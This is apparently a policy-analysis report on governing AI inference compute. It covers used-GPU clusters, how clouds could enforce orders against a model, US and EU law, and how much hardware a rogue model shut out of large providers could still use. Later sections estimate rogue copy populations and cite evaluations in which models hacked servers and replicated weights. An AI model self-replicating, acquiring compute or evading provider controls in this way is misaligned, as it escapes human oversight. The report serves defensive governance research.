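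Each V100 has only 16 GB of memory, so a 70-billion-parameter model has to be spread over many of them. Most inference software splits each layer between several GPUs, which have to exchange a lot of data. DumpsterCluster's custom software instead gives each GPU whole layers, as in the internet chains above, and the servers' ordinary processors transfer the results while the GPUs work on other requests.

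The table shows the reported results for Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. "Long answers" means about 200 tokens of input and up to 1,024 of output, and "long prompts" means about 1,260 tokens of input and up to 128 of output. The costs cover hardware over three years and electricity at US prices.

| | 128 used V100s | 8 used H100s | 8 new B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price in the calculation | $7,680 | $148,000 | $600,000 |
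| Tokens a second, long answers | 2,536 | 10,372 | 24,695 |
| Tokens a second, long prompts | 1,512 | 19,885 | 37,045 |
| Cost per million tokens, long answers | $0.15 | $0.16 | $0.26 |
| Cost per million tokens, long prompts | $0.26 | $0.09 | $0.18 |

The cluster produced about a quarter as many tokens as eight H100s for long answers and less than a tenth as many for long prompts, though Cao and colleagues call this throughput competitive. The cost per token is closer, but the V100 price covers only the GPUs, while the B200 price covers a complete system. Using the cluster's full $22,000 price would raise the V100 cost for long answers from $0.15 to about $0.21.

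There is more reason to doubt the speeds than the prices. Every result for 128 GPUs is an exact multiple of the result for a smaller group. For example, 16 GPUs produced 317 tokens a second on long answers, and the result for 128 GPUs is 2,536, exactly eight times as many. The researchers probably measured the small group and multiplied. This is a reasonable approximation, because independent copies of a model don't slow each other down much. But they also write that moving from 4 to 128 GPUs made an 8-billion-parameter model about 7.6 times faster, which contradicts the 32-fold increase in their table unless the two figures come from different tests.

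The electricity figures look low too. A cost of $0.12 per million tokens at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour means one kilowatt-hour per million tokens. At 2,536 tokens a second, the cluster would draw about 9 kilowatts, or 70 watts per GPU. Nvidia rates this version of the V100 at up to 300 watts. GPUs that spend much of their time waiting draw less, but the 16 servers and their network equipment also need power. If the cluster actually drew 20 kilowatts, electricity alone would cost about $0.26 per million tokens, and old chips would be a poor choice for anyone paying US electricity prices.

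The cluster had 58 incidents in a year, and the operators fixed 50 of them by resetting something. The other eight were hardware failures, five in processors, two in network cards and only one in a GPU. The researchers had tested the used GPUs before installing them and kept 10% more than they needed, so buyers who skip these steps could have more problems.

Used chips are therefore a bad way to compete with a large cloud, but they can provide enough memory for a very large model at a low price. DumpsterCluster's 128 GPUs have 2,048 GB of memory in total, four times what the weights of a trillion-parameter model need at four bits each. Cao and colleagues did not test a model that large, and V100s have no hardware for four-bit arithmetic, so the speed is unknown. The weights alone would fit on 32 V100s, which would cost about $1,900, not including the servers.

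Those low prices depend on weak demand. Cao and colleagues point out that if many people copied their approach, used GPUs would become more expensive. Newer chips have kept much more of their value. A used 40 GB A100, released two years after the V100, still cost about $1,900 in March 2026.

### What models these machines can run

How useful a person's own hardware is for inference depends on the models available to run on it. Epoch AI compares models with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, a gap of about 8 points, which is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, the lag was three months.

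Other comparisons give longer lags. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to new tasks. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives 6–7 months for cyber capabilities, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

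The leading open-weight models are too big for a gaming PC. Kimi K2.6 needs at least sixteen of the best gaming cards, so the four-month lag applies to somebody who can afford a small cluster or rent a large server. Epoch AI last estimated the lag for a single card in August 2025. It found that the best models that fit on one top gaming GPU, which then cost less than $2,500, matched the performance leading models had reached 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

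Judging by the 2026 scores, this estimate still seems about right. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch AI lists as a hosted model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 on the index in February 2026. Its weights would take up about 17.5 GB at four bits. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 when it came out in April 2025, so the small model had not quite caught up after ten months. The interval around its score is 141 to 151, so the lag could be several months shorter or longer. The hosted version may also be better than the one people can download, and quantisation could lower the downloaded model's score a little further.

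By the time a model can run on a gaming card, the leading models have become more capable. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, nearly 12 points above Qwen 3.5 Flash. Restricting large data centres could therefore keep the newest open-weight capabilities from most private owners for some months, but it would not affect the models that already fit on their cards.

### How many capable machines there are

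Nobody publishes a count of the privately owned GPUs that could run a useful model, but user numbers for the gaming platform Steam allow a rough estimate. Valve, which runs Steam, reported about 132 million monthly users for 2021. If 2–3% of them have a card with at least 24 GB of memory, roughly in line with Steam's hardware surveys, there are about 2.6 to 4 million such cards. The true number could well be higher, because Steam has grown since 2021 and the estimate omits people who don't use it.

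At the previous section's conversion rates for the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090, the 2.6 to 4 million cards would equal 0.3 to 1.6 million H100e. Including them in the world total would lower the five hyperscalers' share of computing power only slightly, from 71% to between 66% and 70%. The cards could still provide more computing power than CoreWeave had at the end of 2025.

Most of these cards aren't available for inference at any given moment, because their owners are playing games or have switched the PC off. If 1% were, that would be 26,000 to 40,000 cards. That share can rise quickly when owners are paid, as the rush to mine Pearl showed.

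Smaller models can run on many more machines. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 4 GB of memory at four bits per parameter and fits on most gaming cards sold in recent years, so tens of millions of PCs could run one. Apple computers with plenty of memory add to the total, as do old data-centre chips. Nvidia shipped more than three million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to figures cited by Cao and colleagues, who expect data centres to replace such chips after about three years. Many of those GPUs could reach the second-hand market soon.

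Internet scans detect a small part of this hardware in use. In January 2026 the security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 computers in 130 countries that ran Ollama, a popular free program for running models locally, and accepted requests from anyone on the internet. The firms counted these computers over roughly ten months, so the number online at any one time was much smaller.

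The scan could both miss machines and count some more than once. Ollama accepts requests only from the same computer unless the owner changes a setting, and most home routers block incoming connections, so the scan misses private servers with ordinary security. It also misses servers that use other software. But a home computer whose internet address changes every few weeks can look like several machines. Ollama also runs on computers without a GPU, so some of the 175,000 could handle only very small models. The figure is best understood as a count of carelessly configured servers, and the number of people running models privately is probably many times larger.

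## How a restriction on inference works through a few large providers

A government could send an order to the six firms that own about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, but not to every owner of a gaming PC. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments should use compute providers, the firms that supply AI companies with computing power, much as they use banks. Banks have to identify their customers, keep records and block illegal payments, so the government only has to supervise the banks.

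### The four roles of a compute provider

As a securer, a provider protects the models and data on its machines, which makes model weights harder to steal. As a record keeper, it records who used how much computing power, so investigators can later trace a harmful model to a person or company. As a verifier, it checks who its customers are and whether they are using the chips as they said they would. As an enforcer, it refuses, limits or ends a customer's access.

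Providers already have much of what these roles require. They have to know which customer has which machines in order to bill them. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often also record how heavily the chips are used and how much the machines communicate, because this helps them improve their services.

The proposal applies only to customers with enough computing power to train the most advanced models or run them at scale. For training in 2024, that meant tens of thousands of chips. This spares almost all customers the paperwork and leaves each provider with few enough cases to examine properly. The scheme is therefore not designed to find a model running on eight or sixteen chips.

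### One order, step by step

Suppose a regulator wants a large cloud to block an open-weight model that criminals are using to break into computers. The order could name a company that runs the model, or only the model itself.

#### Finding the account

If the order names a company, the provider searches its customer records, which usually include names, billing addresses, payment details and the IP addresses customers log in from. Customers can falsify much of this. A provider can investigate further, as banks do with risky customers, and find out who ultimately owns a company. This is practical for a few very large customers, but checking everyone who rents a single GPU would be slow and expensive.

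The company may also get its computing power through a reseller, in which case the cloud's records contain the reseller's name and the search finds nothing.

#### Finding the model

If the order names only the model, the provider can start with its own model service, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The provider knows which model answered each request on that service, which account sent the request and how many tokens it used.

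It is much harder to find a model on chips that customers rent and run themselves. The provider knows how many chips each customer has and for how long, and customers can hardly falsify that. It can use these numbers to calculate an upper limit on the work done:

operations ≤ number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds rented

A machine with eight H100s can perform about 16 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. Kimi K2.6 needs about 64 billion operations per token, so the machine can process at most about 250,000 tokens a second, and far fewer if most of them are output. This limits how much a customer could do with the model, but the limit is the same for every customer with the same machine.

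Usage patterns provide a little more information, because large training runs keep chips at a fairly constant load, while the load from inference rises and falls with users' requests. Researchers have trained software to recognise workloads from such signals. In one test on more than 3,000 recorded jobs, the software told ten model designs apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that the software would be as accurate in a real cloud, because the researchers mostly generated the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware.

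Even 95% accuracy would be too low for enforcement. Suppose a cloud has 100,000 inference jobs, ten of which run the forbidden model, and the software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would flag nine or ten of those ten jobs and about 5,000 others, so only about one flag in 500 would be correct. The software also identifies only a model's design, so it can't distinguish models that share one, as Kimi K2.6 and K2.5 do.

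To tell whether a customer is running a forbidden model, the provider would have to inspect the customer's software, weights or requests. Cloud providers promise not to do this unless they need to keep their machines working or the law compels them. Some newer chips also support confidential computing, which can hide their contents from the provider. This technique might one day let customers prove which model they are running without revealing anything else, but a customer running a forbidden model has no reason to offer that proof.

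#### Stopping it

Once the provider has found the account, it can easily stop it because it controls the hardware. It can revoke the customer's access and shut down the machines, or take milder steps such as slowing the customer down, taking away some of the chips or ending one job. Heim and colleagues consider account-level enforcement highly feasible, since providers already use it widely. They considered model-level enforcement impossible in 2024 unless the provider looks at the customer's code or data.

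The type of service therefore determines how precisely a cloud can carry out the order.

| How the customer gets inference | What the cloud can see | What it can't see without inspecting content or asking | Who can stop only the named model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud's own model service | Account, model, tokens | Who uses the customer's app | The cloud |
| Chips rented from the cloud | Account, chips, hours, power, traffic | Model, prompts, answers | The customer |
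| An inference platform on the cloud's chips | The platform's account, chips and traffic | The platform's customers and their models | The platform |
| A reseller of the cloud's chips | The reseller's account, chips and traffic | The final customer and the model | The final customer |

#### Passing the order on

An inference platform such as Fireworks looks like one big customer to the cloud that rents it chips. Fireworks knows which models it runs, so the cloud can forward an order to remove a model and Fireworks can carry it out. If a platform refuses, the cloud's main remaining option is to cut it off, which would also stop the work of all the platform's other customers. A cloud would probably hesitate to do that to a platform that processes trillions of tokens a day.

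If one of the providers behind OpenRouter drops the model, OpenRouter can send its customers' requests to another that still offers it. So the regulator would have to send the order to OpenRouter as well, or to all the providers at once.

Each extra firm can delay the order. A reseller has to identify its own customer and ask its lawyers whether the order is valid, and it may challenge the order in court. If the reseller is in another country, the regulator may first need help from that country's government. Meanwhile, the customer can look for machines elsewhere. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report in a standard format and share some information with each other, which would make it harder to split one job between several clouds.

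### Two customers that Microsoft cut off

In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company investigated using its own business records, without reading the customer's files. It found evidence that the Israeli defence ministry was using Microsoft's AI services and its storage in the Netherlands. In September Microsoft disabled some of the services the unit used and left the ministry's other services running.

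Microsoft could act quite precisely without seeing any content, but only after journalists had told it where to look, and the process took about seven weeks. By then, the Guardian reported, the unit had moved its data out of the Dutch data centre and was planning to put it on Amazon's cloud. An inference request can be redirected faster than files can be moved, so seven weeks would be far too slow for a model that can run on any suitable machine.

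The other customer was Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns a large stake. The EU sanctioned Nayara in July 2025, and a few days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other office services. Nayara sued Microsoft in Delhi, arguing that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. EU sanctions had led a US company to cut off a customer in India.

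### How ready the technical controls are

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor what a model service does, seven verify claims about it, and seven restrict it. The paper rates each mechanism by how close its technology is to commercial use.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology | 15 |
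| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling | 2 |
| Requires R&D | Important parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | The mechanism exists only as an academic idea | 1 |

The 15 mechanisms include counting each customer's tokens, linking requests to accounts, limiting how many requests a customer can send, restricting where a model runs, and suspending access. Mechanisms that could prove which model produced an answer are further from being ready. Ansari rates one of these, an attestation from a protected part of the chip, as near-term. Another is a mathematical proof that comes with each answer, but producing one for a large model takes far too much computing.

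The rating "currently deployable" does not measure whether a mechanism would withstand cheating. For example, Ansari includes reports of how models performed on safety and capability tests, although those reports rely on the developer's honesty. The evidence also comes from the documentation of four model services, run by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Customers who rent bare chips and install their own software avoid the token counts and output filters. The 15 mechanisms therefore show much more about what a cloud provider could do on its own model service than about what it could do with the chips it rents out.

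Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person then rated a random seven of the 20. They agreed on five, or 71%. Some agreement would happen by chance, so Ansari reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

This gives 0.53, which implies a chance agreement of about 39%. Ansari's headline figure is 0.74, from a version of kappa that gives little weight to small disagreements. Both disagreements were by a single step. With only seven ratings, one more disagreement would change either figure considerably. The second rater was more cautious both times, and using their scores would reduce the 15 deployable mechanisms to 13.

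#### Who could defeat them

Ansari also asks how well each mechanism would work against opponents with low, medium or high resources. The two roles in the analysis that matter most for clouds are users, who send requests to somebody else's service, and operators (Ansari calls them deployers), who run it.

| Opponent | Low resources | Medium resources | High resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 of 20 adequate | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
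| Operator | 9 of 20 adequate | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Ansari rates no mechanism fully effective against an operator with the resources of a state. Seventeen are rated inadequate and three partly effective: attestation, cryptographic signatures on a model's use of tools, and limits on the number of requests.

This result follows almost directly from how Ansari defines the opponent. A state can run a model in its own data centres, where a commercial cloud's controls don't apply. Ansari gives request limits partial credit, arguing that even a state would need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That seems generous, since a state might not want to sell anything.

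A rogue model running on rented chips would count as an operator in this scheme, probably one with low or medium resources. Only attestation and signatures are adequate against a medium-resource operator, and neither would help much here, because none of the four model services offers attestation to its customers yet and the signatures work only for models on the signing company's own platform. The mechanisms adequate against a low-resource operator include identity checks and control over who gets access. Whether a cloud would stop a rogue model therefore depends heavily on how carefully it checks who is renting its chips.

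### The law in December 2026

The US currently has strict rules about which foreign companies may use advanced chips, but far fewer about which models may run on them.

President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the government, and told the Commerce Department to make clouds report such runs by foreign customers. It set no threshold for inference, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Even while in force, the order would have been a weak basis for stopping a model. According to Heim and colleagues, the government could make clouds restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but it had no similar power over customers in the US.

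#### Identifying customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud providers to establish which customers were foreign and keep those customers' names, payment details and internet addresses. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, objected that US customers would also have to prove their status. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* adds that the proposed duty to report foreign customers' training runs would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers can tell the government without legal process. The revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for those reports, and the fate of the rest of the proposal is unclear.

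#### Remote access to chips

A new rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, goes further. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). The bureau wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they weren't allowed to buy.

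Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives restricted companies more than a certain amount of computing power. Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or about 20 other countries, including Russia and Iran. Data centres that already exceed that amount have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

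The rule also covers intermediaries. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it applies to customers who train or provide models for a restricted company, and it treats linked data centres as a single data centre. If a data centre's operator won't identify its customers, the supplier is presumed to know that the use is forbidden. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes such a refusal more mildly, as a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve. Either way, a supplier has a strong reason to ask who its customers' customers are, which is information a cloud lacks when it tries to pass an order down a chain.

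The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", calculated as

trillions of operations per second × number of bits per operation.

The limit equals about 758 H100s, since each H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate of 750.

That is small for training a leading model but large for inference. It equals about four racks of GB200 chips, which could generate roughly 1.7 million tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if requests were short. A restricted company could serve almost 50,000 people at once, at 35 tokens a second each, without reaching the threshold. A rogue model on a single machine would be far below it.

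#### Doubts about the legal basis

The bureau's authority is also open to challenge. It advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this support seems to imply the bureau lacked that power.

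The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now claims that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) openly mocks that claim, because companies had built data centres in South-East Asia on the understanding that such rentals were legal.

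Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill. The three bills mainly concern sales of chips and chip-making equipment, and none had become law. Nvidia has meanwhile set its own limit, telling buyers that it would no longer sell to firms that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A chip maker with Nvidia's market share can influence small clouds that no regulator has contacted.

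#### The European Union

The EU has a more direct power over models. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. These enforcement powers began in August 2026, but they apply to the developer, not to a cloud that only rents out chips. A recall would do little about a rogue model, because its developer has already lost control of it. EU sanctions can make firms stop serving a particular customer, as in Nayara's case, but they have to name a person or organisation.

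### Whether few firms make enforcement easy

A regulator working with six firms can learn how their systems work, agree on a contact at each who answers at night, and rehearse an order before it needs to issue one. Each firm also serves several AI developers, so one set of procedures covers many models. These are advantages over dealing with hundreds of small clouds, but relying on so few firms also creates problems.

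#### Providers with a stake in the models

The largest providers are poorly suited to enforcing a restriction neutrally. Google develops its own models, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer with close ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. A provider that hasn't invested in a developer can still have money at stake. If SpaceX were ordered to stop serving Claude, it could lose the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays for Colossus 1.

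Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers, licences that a provider could lose, and limits on the closest partnerships. They would also apply the rules to a company's own use of its chips, so that Google, for instance, couldn't avoid the rules by not counting itself as a customer.

The conflict is different for a rogue model. A developer gains nothing from a copy it doesn't control, so it would probably want the cloud's help in stopping it. But admitting that a model has escaped could bring lawsuits and new regulation, so the developer might try to deal with it quietly first. If the developer also owns the cloud, there may be no other firm able to notice the escape. Whistleblowers and outside inspectors would be especially useful in that case.

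#### Mistaken cut-offs

An interrupted training run can usually resume from a saved copy with some loss of time, but when inference stops, the people using the service notice immediately, and they may include hospitals or banks. A mistaken cut-off is also more likely when the regulator knows only the model's name. In the earlier example, where one flag in 500 was correct, cutting off every flagged customer would make sense only if leaving the model running did about 500 times as much harm as one mistaken cut-off.

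A provider can limit the harm from mistakes by starting with a mild measure. It could slow down a suspicious job while it asks the customer for an explanation, much as a bank holds a payment. Heim and colleagues also call for a way to appeal and have mistakes corrected. These steps work well against a company that is breaking a licensing rule, but less well against a rogue model, which could use the extra hours to copy itself to other machines. So it would make sense to agree in advance on what evidence justifies an immediate shutdown, and on who compensates the customer if that evidence is wrong.

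#### Different jurisdictions

All five hyperscalers have their headquarters in the US, so an American order is powerful even when the machines are abroad, which other governments may resent. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US used its surveillance law to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts. They worry that foreign customers who distrust American oversight will move to other providers. Ansari describes how one request can involve four countries if the user, the provider, the chip maker and the data centre are each in a different one. Any of them might have its own rules about whether the request may run and who may see the records.

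Heim and colleagues want an international body similar to the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. They also discuss a "club" of countries that share oversight rules and supply advanced chips only to places that adopt them. The new US rule already uses chips as leverage in this way, but without a club of countries. That leverage lasts only as long as other countries need American chips, and Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia in China.

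Ansari gives an argument for controls on inference that critics of American dominance might accept. Most countries have no large training clusters to regulate, but they do have users and businesses that run models, so they may have real influence only through rules on inference.

#### One break-in, many chips

The systems that let a provider stop any of its machines can also start them, so an intruder who gained control of those systems could run a model on the provider's hardware without renting anything. One ten-thousandth of Google's computing power is equivalent to about 500 H100s, or roughly 60 machines with eight H100s each. On paper, each such machine has enough memory for one copy of Kimi K2.6. If the intruder could also change the provider's records, an order to stop the model might have no effect.

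Heim and colleagues think that when both provider and customer are careful, security is good enough against most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed expert groups. They want governments to set stricter standards for providers that can host the most advanced models. A rogue model with strong hacking skills might belong with the state-backed groups, and it could already be running on the servers of the provider that is supposed to stop it.

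Spreading the same chips among hundreds of small firms would limit what an intruder could gain from one break-in, but many of those firms would have weaker security and no overnight monitoring. A large provider can afford security specialists and can compare records from separate systems. If a group of machines is using a lot of electricity and no customer is paying for them, the provider should investigate. This check works best if an intruder who gets into the system that controls the machines can't use it to reach the system that records their power use.

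## What a model shut out of the large providers could still use

Suppose Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle all refuse to run a particular model, and nobody else does. The most computing power the model could still use is

remaining capacity = T × (1 − Σ sᵢeᵢ).

T is the world total, sᵢ is the share that firm i owns, and eᵢ is the fraction of its capacity that firm i manages to deny to the model. Customers had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI puts the five firms' combined share at 71%. If all five deny the model all of their capacity, 5.8 million H100e remain. If each denies 99%, 5.9 million remain. If Google denies only 90% and the other four deny all of theirs, 6.3 million remain.

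The extra capacity at 99% is 142,000 H100e, which is small compared with 5.8 million but more than five times the highest estimate for the marketplaces Vast.ai and Salad combined. A small leak at a large cloud could therefore give a rogue model more computing capacity than both marketplaces.

A rogue model would need very little of the remainder. One thousandth of it is 5,800 H100e, or 725 servers with eight H100s each.

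### How much a new customer could get

Most of the 5.8 million H100e would be unavailable to a new customer. The table corrects for chips that aren't running, aren't for rent, already have a customer or can't hold the model.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned outside the five firms, H100e | 5.8 million | 5.8 million | 5.8 million |
| Share installed and running | 60% | 70% | 80% |
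| Share of those for rent to new customers | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Share of those free at a given moment | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Left for a small model, H100e | 3,500 | 41,000 | 464,000 |
| Share in servers that can hold a trillion-weight model | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Left for a trillion-weight model, H100e | 1,700 | 28,000 | 418,000 |

The first percentage is Epoch AI's estimate of the share of the world's chips that were running, applied here to the chips outside the five firms. The range for free machines is based on two small samples. Customers left 22% of the hours unused on the network that Li and colleagues measured, and only 6% of Vast.ai's budget machines were free during the rush to mine Pearl. The share of suitable servers is a guess.

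The share for rent is the least certain number and the one that affects the answer most. Vast.ai and Salad together have at most 0.5% of the remainder, and small neoclouds certainly rent out more than that, so 2% is a cautious minimum. The share could reach 40% only if neoclouds owned most of the unlisted hardware and rented it freely to strangers, but many of them have long contracts with a few big customers. Going from 2% to 40% changes the answer by a factor of 20. Uncertainty about the share that is free changes it by a factor of five, and uncertainty about the other two percentages by less than two each. Lowering the five firms' effectiveness from 100% to 90% would add only about a quarter to the total. A government that wanted a better estimate would learn more by asking neoclouds how much they rent to new customers than by refining the count of chips.

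The true value is unlikely to be near either end, since that would require every guess to be wrong in the same direction. But there are ways around the corrections. A customer with money can outbid others, so the number of "free" machines depends partly on price. A model that broke into servers could use chips that nobody had offered for rent. Without the rental step, the middle estimate for a small model rises from 41,000 to about 400,000 H100e, and how much of that the model could use depends on the owners' security. The table also leaves out gaming PCs and any growth since the end of 2025.

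### How many copies would fit

A model with 27 billion weights fits on one data-centre chip. Air, Volkov and colleagues ran one of that size on a single A100 with 80 GB of memory (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). Kimi K2.6, with a trillion weights, needs a server with eight H100s. Some leading models may have more than 5 trillion weights, according to Nolan (*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). At four bits per weight, 5 trillion weights take up 2.5 terabytes and need about five servers with eight H100s each.

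| Capacity | Copies with 27 billion weights | Copies with 1 trillion | Copies with 5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth of the remainder | 5,800 | 725 | 145 |
| Low estimate | 3,500 | 220 | 40 |
| Middle estimate | 41,000 | 3,600 | 700 |
| High estimate | 464,000 | 52,000 | 10,000 |

These figures treat all the capacity as H100s. The last column is probably too high, because it assumes free servers come in linked groups of five.

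One copy of the weights can run many agents at once, so the number of copies understates how much work they could do. After loading Kimi's weights, a server with eight H100s has 140 GB of memory left, enough for about 30 agents, each with a conversation of 128,000 tokens. The server could read its whole memory about 40 times a second, so each agent could get up to 40 tokens a second. At 30 agents per server, 725 servers could run more than 20,000 agents.

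At $2.40 per H100-hour, the average in the cheapest price tier described earlier, renting one server costs about $460 a day, or $15 for each of the 30 agents it runs. Renting all 725 servers would cost about $330,000 a day. A model that earned $15 a day per agent could pay its own rent, so the cost alone would not stop a competent model.

Sharing servers also greatly reduces the hardware that a forecast rogue population would need. Ånestrand's (2025) scenario *AI 2027*, which extends a well-known forecast of the same name, imagines about 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026. If each ran Kimi on its own server, they would need 800,000 H100e, well above the high estimate. At 30 instances per server, they would need about 27,000, close to the middle estimate. The scenario is a forecast, not evidence of what has happened, but hardware outside the five firms could physically support that many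 instances.

### Three aims that need different coverage

A government might restrict inference to prevent any rogue copy from running, to keep the number of copies low, or to deny a rogue model the scale it would need to improve itself quickly. An order to the five firms would affect each aim very differently.

The order can't prevent every copy from running, because a trillion-weight model needs only one server and hundreds of thousands would remain outside the order. Extending it to more firms has limited effect, since the model needs only one of them to accept it. If a model applies to n providers and each independently refuses it with probability p, the chance that all of them refuse is pⁿ. With 50 providers that each refuse 95% of the time, that chance is only 8%. With 100 providers that each refuse 99% of the time, it is 37%. Providers that share information would do better, because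 one that refused the model could warn the others.

The number of copies depends on how fast they multiply and how fast defenders remove them. If a population doubles every three days, defenders have to remove about 21% of it every day to stop its growth. At that rate, one copy could become about a million in 60 days if defenders removed none and the copies never ran out of machines. A restriction slows this growth by making machines more expensive and harder to get, but it sets a firm limit only once the copies have filled the available hardware. Losing access to Google's chips would have little effect on a population that grows slowly because its copies earn little.

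Denying such a model large-scale compute is much more realistic. The middle estimate of 41,000 H100e is about 5% of what OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025. Even under the high estimate, the chips would be in small groups of machines at many firms, whereas a large training run needs chips with fast links to each other. Any supplier would also notice a customer trying to rent 100,000 linked chips, and few suppliers outside the largest firms have that many.

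The argument has two weaknesses. First, nobody knows how much computing power rapid self-improvement would take. Improving the software around a model, or training it further on a narrow skill, takes far less than training a new one. In Ånestrand's scenario, rogue models are limited to those two methods and remain well behind the leading laboratories. Second, a rogue model could benefit from other people's research. If open-weight models continue to trail the best closed ones by a few months, an agent could switch to a better open-weight model whenever a company released one, without training anything.

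### What tests show about getting hardware

The most systematic tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *RepliBench* breaks autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping access to them. AISI ran the 20 families of tasks in an isolated environment and simulated outside services, such as payment processors and clouds, where it could.

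The best of the first seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of them in their hardest versions. The measure is pass@10, the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

where p is the chance of success in one attempt. A model needs a p of only about 7% to reach 50%. That is a generous measure for a task with one chance, but it may be the right one for a customer who can apply to many providers.

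Models did well at using providers' websites and choosing machines of the right size. They failed completely at a simulated identity check, though AISI expected newer image generators to change that. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

Results improved quickly after that. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models passed 60% by summer 2025. Models were still best at simplified tasks for getting money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on a computer and staying there. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing.

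#### Complete replication

AISI tested the steps separately. Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested a whole sequence in which a model had to break into a server and leave a working copy of an open-weight model on it. The table shows how often the full sequence worked on the first target.

| Model | Success, excluding refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
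| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open-weight | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they have no access to their own. A closed model would also have to get out of its developer's systems, a step this experiment leaves out.

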